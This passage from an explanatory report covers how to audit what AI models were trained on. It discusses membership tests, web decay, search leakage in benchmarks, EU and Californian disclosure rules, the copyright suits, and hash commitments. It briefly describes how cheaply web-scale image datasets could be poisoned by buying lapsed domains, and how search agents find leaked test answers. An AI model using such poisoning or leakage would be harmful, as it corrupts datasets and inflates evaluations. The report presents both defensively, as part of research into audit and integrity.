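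These figures show that a positive result from such a test is much stronger evidence than a negative one. If an auditor again starts from a 30% chance that the developer used a paper, a positive result at the 1% error rate raises that to about 87%. A negative result lowers it only to about 27%. A failed search of a good archive would lower it much more.

Whole collections are easier to judge than single papers. When half the papers in a collection had been in the training data, the test flagged about 75% of collections of 30 papers and all collections of 100. But when Niu and colleagues tried to list the individual papers that had been in the training data, with at most 10% of the entries wrong on average, the list included fewer than one in ten of those papers. A publisher could therefore have strong evidence that a developer used its journals and still be unable to identify most of the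 articles used.

The method worked much better on fine-tuning data, which developers often train on several times. At a 1% error rate, it identified 53.5% of the medical questions and answers used in fine-tuning.

The guarantees against false accusations depend on exchangeability. If the real distribution of scores differs from an exchangeable one by at most δ, the error rate can rise by up to δ. In one of the paper's checks, filling the comparison set with unusually long answers pushed the proportion of false accusations above the guaranteed limit of 10%. The framework's test on books also still relies on publication dates, treating books published by 2021 as members and books from 2023 as non-members.

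An outsider auditing a commercial model may also struggle to get what the method requires, which is token probabilities and a few documents that the developer has confirmed it did or didn't use. For the unused texts, Niu and colleagues suggest material published after the model's release, but this brings back the problem with dates, and they list correcting for it as an open question. Secrecy is a bigger obstacle than decay, since a developer could solve most of these problems by setting aside a random sample of its data before training and giving it to auditors.

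### How decay spoils the comparison

The date on a live page doesn't reliably show when its text was written. If a page dated 2015 was rewritten last month, an auditor who tests the current wording is testing text that wasn't in the model's training data.

Even small edits can make these tests miss a training text. Duan and colleagues took texts from the Pile's training data and replaced one token in each with a random one. A test set to wrongly flag 10% of unused texts flagged fewer than 1% of these altered training texts. A random token makes a text unusually hard to predict, so ordinary editing should have less effect. But when they replaced 5% of the tokens with words of similar meaning, the tests still flagged only 2% to 8% of the texts. If a page has changed since the training data was collected, a negative result on the current version is therefore almost no evidence that the model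 didn't see the original, and the auditor needs a capture from the time of collection.

The end date of a model's training data is also uncertain. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023. When the prompt stated that the cutoff was November, the model gave the correct date of a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents on 15 November. The researchers admit that the answer could have been a guess, because news reports had discussed the visit in October. The model's release date is a safer boundary, but using it means the auditor's comparison texts must be even newer.

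New crawls also contain a lot of old text. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023. They measured each model's perplexity on every version and called the month with the lowest perplexity the model's "effective cutoff" for Wikipedia. For models trained on the Pile, this was March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in that corpus. The RedPajama models were trained on a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but their effective cutoff was in 2019.

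The gap came from the training data. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama were versions from before 2023, mostly from Common Crawl, and deduplication had missed them because they differed slightly from one another. Another corpus, RefinedWeb, excluded wikipedia.org, but Cheng and colleagues still found Wikipedia text in it that came from other sites.

Deleting a leaked test from its original page does not keep copies on other sites out of later crawls. A newly published page may also be an unsafe comparison text, because its wording may have been on another site for years. If a page has gone through many versions, the model may have learned mostly from old ones that only an archive still has.

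Link rot causes a different bias, because the old pages that still load are not a random sample of the pages a crawler copied. Suppose an auditor takes surviving pages from 2019 as suspected members and pages from last month as non-members. The newer group will include many job adverts and event notices, while nearly all such pages from 2019 will have disappeared. A test could separate the two groups by this difference without detecting any trace of training.

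Das and colleagues recommend avoiding this by studying models whose developers chose the training data at random from a larger pool. The smaller versions of DataComp's CommonPool meet this condition because they are random samples of the full list. Many of the pictures no longer load, but because the addresses in each version were chosen at random, link rot should affect members and non-members equally, leaving a smaller but still fair comparison. Pictures that have changed since training are still a problem, because the auditor would be testing the wrong file.

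Image benchmarks are much less reliable without a random split between members and non-members. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* introduces LAION-mi, a benchmark for the image generator Stable Diffusion. Its members come from the part of LAION-5B on which the model was trained, and its non-members come from the part whose captions LAION had translated into English from other languages. The researchers rejected about 75% of the candidate non-members because similar pictures appeared among the English entries. They then selected members whose captions a classifier could not distinguish from the translated ones.

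About 10% of the links were dead when the researchers downloaded the pictures. Even where a link worked, the picture behind it could have changed, or the link could have been dead when Stable Diffusion's makers tried it and later started working again. The researchers thought the second case unlikely but couldn't rule out either one, so they could not guarantee that every picture listed as a member had been in the training data. Any false members would make a test look worse than it is.

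The best test they tried found 2.5% of the members at a 1% false-positive rate. A positive result would raise an auditor's estimate of membership from 30% to only about 52%. Small experiments can be misleading: one test found 99.5% of the members after the researchers had fine-tuned the model on a few hundred Pokémon pictures. Das and colleagues later found 8.9% of LAION-mi's members from the captions alone, using clues such as a kind of blank space that the translation software never produced.

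### Tests that search the web

Some evaluations let a model search the web while it answers, so the answers can leak to it long after training. In forecasting tests, for example, researchers ask a model about an event that has already happened, such as a 2023 election, and limit its searches to pages from before the question opened. This saves them from waiting for events to happen, but it only works if the dates on pages are reliable.

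Paleka and colleagues found that date limits on web searches are often unreliable. They searched for the winner of the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize and limited the results to the months before the October announcement. One result was dated 14 January 2024 but mentioned the prize.

El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured the problem using about 390 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. For each question, they collected about 100 pages from Google and slightly fewer from DuckDuckGo, with each engine's date filter set to the day the question opened. A language model then judged whether each page contained information from after that day.

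| Questions with at least one page that... | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a major clue from after the cutoff | 71% | 81% |
| Revealed the answer | 41% | 55% |

Content drift was a major cause. One question from November 2021 asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. Google returned a database of missile tests first published in 2017 and updated through 2023. It also returned an unchanged article from 2016, but the site now displayed a link beside it to news of a launch in December 2023. Checking a page's own date doesn't always help, since one page marked "last updated" in 2020 mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.

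About 46% of the pages for questions from 2021 and 2022 contained later information, compared with about 27% for 2025. One would expect this difference if pages accumulate edits over time.

El Lahib and colleagues measured how much this inflates scores using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. The model scored 0.24 when it read only clean pages and 0.11 when it read only pages that gave major clues or the answer. The effect would probably be smaller in a normal evaluation, because the model would also read dozens of clean pages and because the team used only questions for which at least one page revealed the answer.

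Filtering out the leaky pages afterwards only partly solves the problem. Paleka and colleagues point out that an article that was later updated may originally have made the wrong outcome look likely. If it is removed, the model doesn't see a misleading source that a real forecaster would have read at the time.

Ordinary question-and-answer tests have a similar problem when the model can search. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, gave six medical tests to Tongyi DeepResearch, an AI agent that searches the web in several steps. The agent came across a page with both the question and the answer for nearly a quarter of the questions in one test, MedMCQA. Google's Gemini Deep Research did so for 60 of 100 questions sampled from another. Many of the copies were on exam-preparation sites and forums, so blocking the official download page would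 not stop an agent from finding them.

It is less clear how much this raised the scores. Wang and colleagues estimate up to 4%, based on 149 questions from the test Humanity's Last Exam. The agent got 24.8% of these right overall, but 20.8% of the questions for which it found no sign of the test online. The difference is about six questions, and the two figures are for different sets of questions, which may not be equally hard. On two of the other tests, the agent did better on the questions with no sign of a leak. The evidence is stronger when the agent found the actual answer online. On MedMCQA, it got 97.5% of those questions right, compared with 87.3% overall.

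Both problems have led researchers to recommend replacing the live web with a frozen collection of pages. The company FutureSearch built one for forecasting by saving pages before the events to be forecast happened. Later edits can't leak into such a collection, and anyone can repeat the test on the same pages.

Some leakage remains because FutureSearch still used Google's current search to rank the saved pages. Paleka and colleagues illustrate the problem with a search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018. The results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only with the pandemic. Ranking pages by simple word counts would avoid this but would probably find worse pages.

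A frozen collection also has to exist before the event. Nobody can now save the web as it stood in November 2021, so a test about that period depends on the incomplete record in the archives. A second problem is that newer models will have learned the outcomes during training, so hiding later pages from them no longer helps. Researchers can avoid both problems by asking about events that haven't happened yet, though they may have to wait months or years for the answers.

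## What laws and court cases require developers to keep and disclose

An outsider who can't see a developer's training data has to rely on statistical tests and old web pages, which rarely establish what a model was trained on. The EU's AI Act and California's AB 2013 now require developers to publish descriptions of their data. Both laws require much less than an auditor needs, and neither makes developers of general-purpose models keep the data itself. The closest inspections so far have come from American copyright lawsuits, in which a court can order a developer to give access to its files.

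### The EU's public summary

The AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, in the EU to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content. Free, open-source models are not exempt. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form developers must fill in. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of older models have until 2 August 2027. The Commission's AI Office could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

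The amount of detail depends on how the developer obtained the data:

| Source of the data | What the developer has to publish |
|---|---|
| Large public datasets, such as Common Crawl | The name and a link |
| Pages collected by the developer's own crawler | The crawler's name and behaviour, the first and last month of collection, the kinds of site, and a list of the biggest domains |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
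| Other private datasets | The names if they are publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| The developer's own users | Which services collected the data |
| Output of other AI models | The names of models on the market, and a description of any others |

A public dataset counts as large if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of its type that the developer used. Developers also report the total size of their data, but only as one of three broad ranges. The top range for text is anything over 10 trillion tokens, so FineWeb and a corpus ten times its size would fall in the same range.

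The list of domains is the most useful part for a website owner. It must contain the top 10% of domains the developer scraped, ranked by the amount of content. Small and medium-sized companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that it was unclear whether to rank text, images and video separately or together, and how to measure the amount of content. A single video can take up as much space as thousands of articles, so a ranking by file size could push most newspapers off the list.

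Even a correctly completed list would leave out a lot. A photographer's portfolio on a blogging platform would appear only under the platform's name, because the template asks for domains in the form "example.com". Pages the developer got from Common Crawl don't count towards the list, since they belong under public datasets. A florist whose blog is missing from the list can therefore conclude almost nothing about whether the developer used it. The European Commission recommends that developers tell rights holders on request whether they scraped a particular domain, but both this and publishing page addresses are voluntary.

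In its defence, the Commission says the law requires only a summary, which should be "generally comprehensive" and not "technically detailed". The AI Office can check whether a developer has filled in the form correctly, but it will not check whether a model was trained on a particular work.

### Checking a summary in 2028 or 2031

Suppose a summary published in 2026 lists a recipe site's domain and gives a collection period of March 2024 to July 2026. If the site's owner checks the server's logs soon, they may show which pages the named crawler fetched and on which days. By 2028 the owner may have deleted the logs, as many sites do after a few months, and rewritten some of the recipes. By 2031 about three in ten of the pages may be gone, judging by Pew's figure for pages between five and six years old. The domain may also belong to someone else, as hiberlink.org now does.

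A perfect web archive would not solve this. It might hold six versions of the crème brûlée recipe from those 28 months, and the domain name would match all of them. To identify the copied version, the owner would need the page's address and either the time of copying or a hash of the content.

Claims about permission are just as hard to check. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary should help rights holders assess whether a developer met the conditions for lawful text and data mining. EU law lets site owners opt out of such mining by companies, but a site could have added or dropped an opt-out at any time during those 28 months.

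Public datasets could be an exception. If a developer named the exact Common Crawl release, an outsider in 2031 could read the captures in its WARC files, with their dates and hashes, provided Common Crawl had kept them. The outsider wouldn't know which pages had passed the developer's filters, but could rule out many pages that weren't in the release. However, the template asks for a dataset's name and a link, and a developer can meet that requirement by linking to Common Crawl's home page without naming the release.

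### California's AB 2013

AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released or substantially modified since 1 January 2022. Developers have to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets on their websites. The statute lists 12 things to include, among them:

- the sources or owners of the datasets
- the number of data points, which can be a general range
- whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information
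- whether the developer bought or licensed the data
- when the developer collected the data and first used it.

The law reaches further back than the EU's rules currently do, and the date of first use is a useful addition. If a developer stopped collecting a dataset in 2023, a test written in 2024 can't be in it. An auditor could still use that fact in 2031, as long as an archive showed when the test first appeared and the developer had given the right date.

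Most of the other items that AB 2013 requires would be as hard to check on the day of publication as five years later. Almost any large web crawl contains copyrighted material, so a developer that answers "yes" when asked whether its data includes any reveals very little. The law does not require a list of domains, the name of a crawler or links to earlier versions of the statement. It also sets no penalty of its own, although the state might be able to enforce it through its general law on unfair competition.

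PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes the first statements from OpenAI and Anthropic as broad and generalised. Both companies kept close to the statute's "high-level summary" wording and left out details of individual datasets. Such statements contain little that anyone could compare with an old page, so web decay has little to do with their weakness.

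### How the published summaries score

For most of the EU law's first year, the largest developers published no summaries. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* reports that OpenAI and Google released new models in 2025 with only very brief descriptions of the training data, much as they had before the law applied. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* suggests that developers were taking advantage of the gap between when the duty took effect and when enforcement began.

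*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) presents a way to grade the summaries. It splits the template into 242 checks, such as whether the developer gave a contact address. Each check is scored 1, 0.5 or 0 and weighted by importance. Averaging the weighted scores gives one grade for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and another for usefulness (whether readers can find and understand it).

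A search in January 2026 found only four training data summaries, along with a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 that Microsoft had not labelled as a summary. It found nothing from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. The best summary, for the Swiss model Apertus, scored 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Phi-4's document scored 33% and 25%. Microsoft had answered a question about the use of public data by writing that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

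Many more summaries appeared as enforcement approached. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the Dublin group where two of the three researchers work, came out on 7 August. The group's tracker, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since grown to 80 summaries and lists another 46 models that appear to need one. The lab has graded 64 of the 80, including these:

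| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

Every graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta received a D+ for usefulness. Small European projects received most of the top grades, which shows that developers can fill in the form properly, though these projects may also have less to lose by doing so.

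A summary can get a good grade without letting an outsider check what is in the data. Bria AI received an A for usefulness in the January assessment, but it trains only on licensed data, and the template requires very little detail about such data. Its summary may comply fully and still not help an auditor find out whether a particular photograph was in the data.

The AI Accountability Lab's August review found that no developer had named the websites it crawled, and most of those that used Common Crawl did not say which release. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments. A list of crawled domains would have been an obvious place to check that claim, but the lab found none in Anthropic's summary.

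OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists only types of site in the space for domain names, such as patent repositories, government resources and document-sharing services. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, gives a similar answer and adds that the sources include sites ending in .com, .org and .net, a description so broad that a future audit is unlikely to prove it wrong.

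OpenAI names one crawler, GPTBot, and gives a collection period of about March 2013 to May 2026, but it was founded in December 2015 and announced GPTBot in 2023. Either someone else collected the oldest material or the dates refer to something other than crawling, and OpenAI doesn't say which. A 13-year period is also too long to match to any one version of a site's terms or robots.txt.

OpenAI also says it takes steps to apply site owners' rules against GPTBot to public web datasets as well as to its own crawling. This could help an owner who blocked GPTBot in 2024 but whose pages Common Crawl had copied in 2018. But OpenAI doesn't say when it checked the rules or which domains it removed, so the owner can't tell whether the block had any effect.

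Successive summaries may not show what changed between models, either. The description of private third-party data in OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* differs from the one in the GPT-6 Astra summary only in the model's name. The underlying datasets may be the same or completely different.

The summaries are online documents, so they can disappear or change. Blankvoort and colleagues saved a copy of each one they graded in case its developer revised it, and had trouble exporting Hugging Face's because it was an interactive web page. The EU template includes a version number and links to earlier versions, but an auditor in 2031 who wants to know what a developer claimed in 2026 may still depend on a copy that someone else saved.

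The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the office asked more than 30 AI companies how they comply with EU copyright rules and contacted developers that had published no summary. A company that ignores such a request can eventually be fined. The requests may lead to more summaries and fuller ones, but the template's limits will remain.

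The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on 100 indicators that cover much more than training data. The average score fell to 40 in the December 2025 edition, from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

The index mostly measures whether a company has disclosed something, not whether anyone can check it. In Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic earns the point for explaining how it acquires data with a passage that lists its sources as public web pages, third-party data, paid contractors, users who opted in and data generated internally. A publisher couldn't use that list to find out whether Anthropic had copied a particular article.

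### What lawyers can see inside a developer's files

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. OpenAI provided two virtual machines with access to its training data so that the newspaper could search for its own articles. By November 2024, lawyers and experts for the Times and the Daily News had spent more than 150 hours searching, according to their letter to the court.

On 14 November OpenAI's engineers erased the search results on one of the machines. They recovered much of the material, but not the folder structure or file names. The newspapers' lawyers said that without these, the recovered files could not be used to work out where OpenAI had used the articles in building its models. The lawyers had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate. OpenAI denied destroying evidence and blamed a change to the machine's settings that the newspapers had requested.

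The training data was still there, so the lawyers could repeat the work, given more time. But the text alone is not enough, even inside a developer's own systems, because an article without a file name or a place in the folder structure has lost its provenance, like a picture whose web page has disappeared.

Authors suing OpenAI in California agreed with the company in September 2024 on rules for inspecting training data. Their representatives could examine the data at OpenAI's San Francisco office, on a secured computer without an internet connection. They had to sign a confidentiality agreement and could not bring recording devices into the room. Such an inspection can show the exact text that a developer holds, which no public summary can. Outsiders generally learn only what appears in public court filings.

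The lawsuit that book authors brought against Anthropic put more on the public record. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup described, from the company's own records, how Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books: nearly 200,000 from Books3, at least five million from the pirate library LibGen, and at least two million from a similar collection called PiLiMi. Anthropic had also bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and thrown away the paper. Researchers could not have learned any of this by studying the live web, even if it had been well preserved.

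### Deleted datasets and the Anthropic settlement

Inspection is useful only if the files still exist. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 listed two book datasets, Books1 and Books2, with 12 billion and 55 billion tokens. Each made up 8% of the training mix. OpenAI later told the court that it had stopped using them for training in late 2021 and deleted them in mid-2022 because they were no longer in use. The two researchers who created them had left the company.

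So OpenAI had disclosed more about these datasets than the EU template would require today, since the template doesn't require exact sizes or each dataset's share of the training mix. But those disclosures didn't show which books the datasets contained. The authors' lawyers say the books came from LibGen, and any remaining proof of the contents has to come from other files, messages and witnesses.

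OpenAI first said that it had deleted the datasets because of "non-use", then argued that its reasons were protected by attorney-client privilege. In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ruled that OpenAI could not give a reason and then claim that the reason was privileged, and ordered it to hand over internal messages about the deletion. OpenAI said it would appeal.

American courts can punish a company for destroying evidence after it should have expected a lawsuit. Authors first sued OpenAI in 2023, about a year after the deletion, so what the company expected in mid-2022 matters a great deal. But an auditor can't examine deleted data, whatever the motive for deleting it. If the duty to preserve data begins only when a lawsuit is foreseeable, it may begin years after the copying, when the data is already gone.

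In September 2025, Alsup provisionally approved a $1.5 billion settlement in the Anthropic case. It requires Anthropic to destroy the files it downloaded from LibGen and PiLiMi, and any copies of them, within 30 days of the final judgment, except for files it has a legal duty to preserve. The settlement does not require Anthropic to destroy any models.

The authors had good reason to want the files destroyed. They had complained that Anthropic took and kept their books, so it would be strange to pay them for the copies and let the company keep them. The settlement also preserves a public list of about 480,000 works, far fewer than seven million because it leaves out duplicates and books without the necessary copyright registration. An author can therefore still show that a book was in the collection. Once the files are gone, it will be much harder to show which edition it was, or whether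 a passage in a model's output matches an error in that copy.

### Why developers keep data secret or delete it

Developers' most familiar reason for not disclosing their training data is that it would reveal trade secrets. How they choose and filter data accounts for much of the difference between models, and a detailed list of sources would help competitors copy those choices. The European Commission partly accepts this argument and does not require developers to reveal the exact mix of their data. In December 2025 xAI sued California over AB 2013, arguing that the law would force it to give away trade secrets.

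Trade secrecy is a stronger reason to withhold some details than others. The proportions of code, news and mathematics in a training mix may well be valuable, but a competitor would probably gain little from learning which Common Crawl release a developer used three years ago. Developers probably keep domain names secret more because of copyright. Publishers could use a list of domains to work out whom to sue, and American courts can award up to $150,000 for each work that a company wilfully infringes.

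Copyright can also make it risky to keep the data. Alsup ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated ones was not. A company that keeps pirated files for later audits is keeping evidence against itself, and storing them may be part of the offence. EU copyright law allows companies to keep copies made for text and data mining only for as long as the mining requires, though research organisations may keep theirs to verify results. It is unclear whether a commercial developer could justify keeping a crawl for five years in case somebody wanted to audit it.

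Privacy is the best argument for deletion. The passports and résumés in CommonPool show that web crawls can collect personal documents, and EU data protection law forbids keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires. Preservation and privacy also conflicted in May 2025, when Wang ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT logs that it would normally have deleted. OpenAI objected that this broke its promises to users. The general order ended that autumn. Any rule that made developers keep training data would need limits on who could search it and for what.

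### Whether decay or access matters more

Even a perfect archive of the web would not show which pages a developer copied. An auditor with the developer's complete training data, including addresses and dates, could read what the model learned from even if the live web had decayed badly and no archive existed. The auditor might have trouble only with things the developer didn't save, such as a site's terms of service on the day of copying. Retention and access therefore seem to matter more than web decay for finding out what went into a model.

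That claim depends on the developer still having good records, which it may not. The AI Act lets developers of older models leave gaps in their summaries where the information is missing or too burdensome to retrieve. Adhikesaven and colleagues traced some dependencies between models that the developers had not known about. Ojewale and colleagues observe that companies often scatter their internal records across separate tools or never make them, and that after something goes wrong, a company often can't reconstruct which data influenced a model.

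Outside records also help auditors check what developers disclose. If a company opened an archive of its 2024 crawl in 2031, auditors could compare it with an independent capture from the week of the crawl to see whether the company had altered or omitted a page.

Web decay does the most harm to people who never reach court. The owner of a small newspaper that closed in 2023 may no longer have its articles, and so has little to base a lawsuit on. The AI developer may hold the best surviving copy. A right to search training data by domain would help this owner more than another archive would, but the EU's version is only a recommendation.

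OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which commits them to keeping technical documentation for ten years after a model's release. This documentation, which the AI Office can ask to see, must describe where the training data came from and how the developer selected it. The code does not require developers to keep the data itself, so by 2031 the description may be all that is left to inspect.

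## Ways of keeping training data checkable after the web has changed

Evidence about training data is much easier to preserve when the data is copied than to reconstruct years later. A publisher or developer can record hashes of the files, keep the files themselves, or publish a short cryptographic commitment to files that stay secret.

### Hashes in address lists

The easiest precaution is to publish a cryptographic hash of each picture next to its web address, as DataComp does, so that people can reject any file that has changed. Carlini and colleagues recommended this as a defence against sabotage, because an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the pictures in LAION-400M by buying lapsed domains for $60 a year. In one of their experiments, replacing 1,000 pictures in that dataset made a model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time.

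Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers of all ten datasets they had studied. Six of the datasets then gained SHA-256 hashes, which are standard 32-byte fingerprints: CC3M, CC12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset. But three newer datasets were released without hashes after the paper first appeared. Two of the old face datasets already had hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them.

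A matching hash is close to proof that a file is the one the publisher hashed, but that may not be the file the publisher first collected. Nobody kept LAION-400M's original image files, so its hashes presumably come from a later download.

A mismatch may mean only that a picture was harmlessly resized, and requiring an exact hash match would have rejected most of the CC3M pictures still online in 2023. Perceptual hashes, which COYO-700M includes, tolerate such changes, as do PhotoDNA's fingerprints. However, perceptual hashes are a weak defence against sabotage, because an attacker can design a different picture with the same hash. Auditors encounter ordinary resizing more often than sabotage, so a list with both exact and perceptual hashes would serve them best.

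Hashes can't recover a lost picture, but they can identify the right one among several archived captures.

### Frozen collections that anyone may copy

A publisher that hosts the files doesn't have to worry about changes to the original sites, but it needs the right to redistribute the content. The simplest way to obtain this right is to collect only material that anyone may copy.

*Public Domain 12M* (Meyer, Padgett and colleagues, 2024) describes PD12M, an image dataset that comes with archived copies of its pictures. The team gathered about 38 million images from museums, libraries, Wikimedia Commons and the nature site iNaturalist, all labelled as public domain or CC0 (a waiver of copyright). They spread the downloads over two months to limit the load on the original sites, then kept the 12.4 million images that passed their filters. Amazon's cloud business hosts the copies under a sponsorship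 programme, so the dataset is unaffected if a museum redesigns its website, but it now depends on its sponsor.

PD12M can still change. Users can flag a picture, for example because it invades someone's privacy, and the platform hides it immediately. After a review, the maintainers either restore it or replace it with a similar one from about 25 million spare images. This keeps the dataset's size and mix stable, which helps researchers compare models. But an auditor may need the exact picture a model learned from. Each item has a changelog, which should at least show that a picture was replaced.

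The collection is also only about 0.2% the size of LAION-5B, and it over-represents older and Western pictures. Its captions come from Florence-2, an AI model trained on copyrighted material that its makers have not fully disclosed. An auditor can trace the pictures to their sources but can't fully trace the captions.

*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of about eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, including patents, court decisions, research papers, old books and code. Ordinary web pages were harder to include because few have an open licence. The team searched 52 Common Crawl crawls for pages with a suitable Creative Commons notice. Many notices covered only one picture on a page, so the team checked the 1,000 domains with the most text by hand and kept only domains where all the content was under such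 a licence.

They then trained two models of 7 billion parameters, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. Both performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, trained with similar computing power. Openly licensed text was therefore enough to match small models from 2023, but it may not be enough for much larger ones. At roughly four bytes per token, eight terabytes is about 2 trillion tokens, while FineWeb has 15 trillion.

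Auditors need a dated record of even an open licence, because the owner may change it later. Kandpal and colleagues warn that this may have happened to text they collected in late 2024. They also excluded several well-known sources because people repost copyrighted work under licences they have no right to grant. A licence on a whole corpus can mislead auditors too. FineWeb's licence covers the collection but not the individual pages, whose authors keep their rights.

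The corpora behind Ai2's Olmo models are larger but legally less secure. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes the main training data for OLMo 2, which combines web pages from DCLM with scientific papers, mathematics, code and Wikipedia. The smaller models made one pass through the data, training on 4 trillion tokens, and the largest trained on 6 trillion. For a later stage of training, *Olmo 3* (2025) adds a separate pool of 2.19 trillion tokens in 2.52 billion documents. Anyone can search this data today, but site owners could try to have their pages removed, as rights holders did with the Pile.

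Open corpora can also be incomplete. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026), in *Can Open Be Too Open?*, note that some developers counted as fully open hold back part of their data. Nvidia, for example, withheld Nemotron 3 data that it had no right to redistribute. If a search of such a corpus finds nothing, the text may still be in the part that was held back.

### Committing to data without publishing it

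A developer that won't release its data can publish a commitment, a short value that binds it to the exact contents without revealing them. The usual method is a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of many documents into a single hash. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposed such a tree for training data.

Suppose a developer has four documents, A, B, C and D.

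1. It hashes each document to get *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*.
2. It joins *a* and *b* and hashes the result to get *e*, then does the same with *c* and *d* to get *f*.
3. It joins *e* and *f* and hashes them to get *r*, the root, which it publishes.

Years later, the developer can prove that C was in the set by giving an auditor C, *d* and *e*. The auditor hashes C to get *c*, hashes *c* with *d* to get *f*, and hashes *e* with *f*. If the result equals the published root, C was in the set. To cheat, the developer would have to find two different inputs with the same hash, which nobody knows how to do with SHA-256.

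Each level of the tree adds one hash to the proof, and doubling the number of documents adds one level. The number of hashes is therefore the base-2 logarithm of the number of documents, rounded up:

| Documents in the set | Hashes in the proof | Size of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 64 bytes |
| 1 million | 20 | 640 bytes |
| 1 billion | 30 | 960 bytes |
| 2.52 billion (the Olmo 3 pool) | 32 | 1,024 bytes |

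The root hash is always 32 bytes. For a billion documents, the developer also has to store about 64 gigabytes of hashes or recompute them when needed, but either is trivial compared with training a large model.

In this simple version, the proof for C reveals *d*, so anyone with a copy of D could hash it and discover that D was also in the set. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes the standard solution, which is to add a secret random number, called a nonce, to the data before hashing it. The developer can use a separate nonce for each document and reveal only the one for C.

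A commitment can also cover a document's history. The design in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) hashes each item together with its source, its licence and a record of how the developer processed it. For the crème brûlée recipe, a developer could include the page's address, when it was copied and a hash of the site's robots.txt file. The developer couldn't then change the date after a dispute began, although the tree can't show that the original date was right.

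The root needs a reliable date as well, or the developer could quietly replace it. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) suggests publishing it in a log that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. Browsers rely on public logs of this kind to detect fraudulent security certificates. Carlini and colleagues suggest something similar for address lists, so that everyone can check they received the same version.

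Nobody can search the root of a hash tree, so a newspaper that wants to know whether its article was in the training set still needs the developer's help. Proving that a document was absent is harder than proving that it was present. If the developer sorts the entries by address before building the tree, it can show that the article's address is missing by producing the two neighbouring entries it would fall between. This works only if someone has checked that the whole list is in order, and the article could still be in the set under another site's address.

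The newspaper also needs its own old text to compare with what the developer produces. Site owners can archive their pages cheaply. *The Ephemeral Web and the Case for Proactive Archiving* (Yorulmazlar, 2026) describes a free program that submitted a school's web pages to the Wayback Machine about 580 times in three months. The hosting service then switched the program off because its code had not changed for 60 days, and Yorulmazlar didn't notice for 12 days. An owner who relies on such a program should set up an alert for when it stops.

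Cryptographic commitments are easy to make, but developers seldom use them. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, observe that claims about how a model was trained are rarely tied cryptographically to the files they describe.

### Whether the model learned from the committed data

A developer could publish a cryptographic commitment to the Common Pile, train on both that dataset and millions of pirated books, and still answer every question about the Common Pile truthfully, with valid Merkle proofs.

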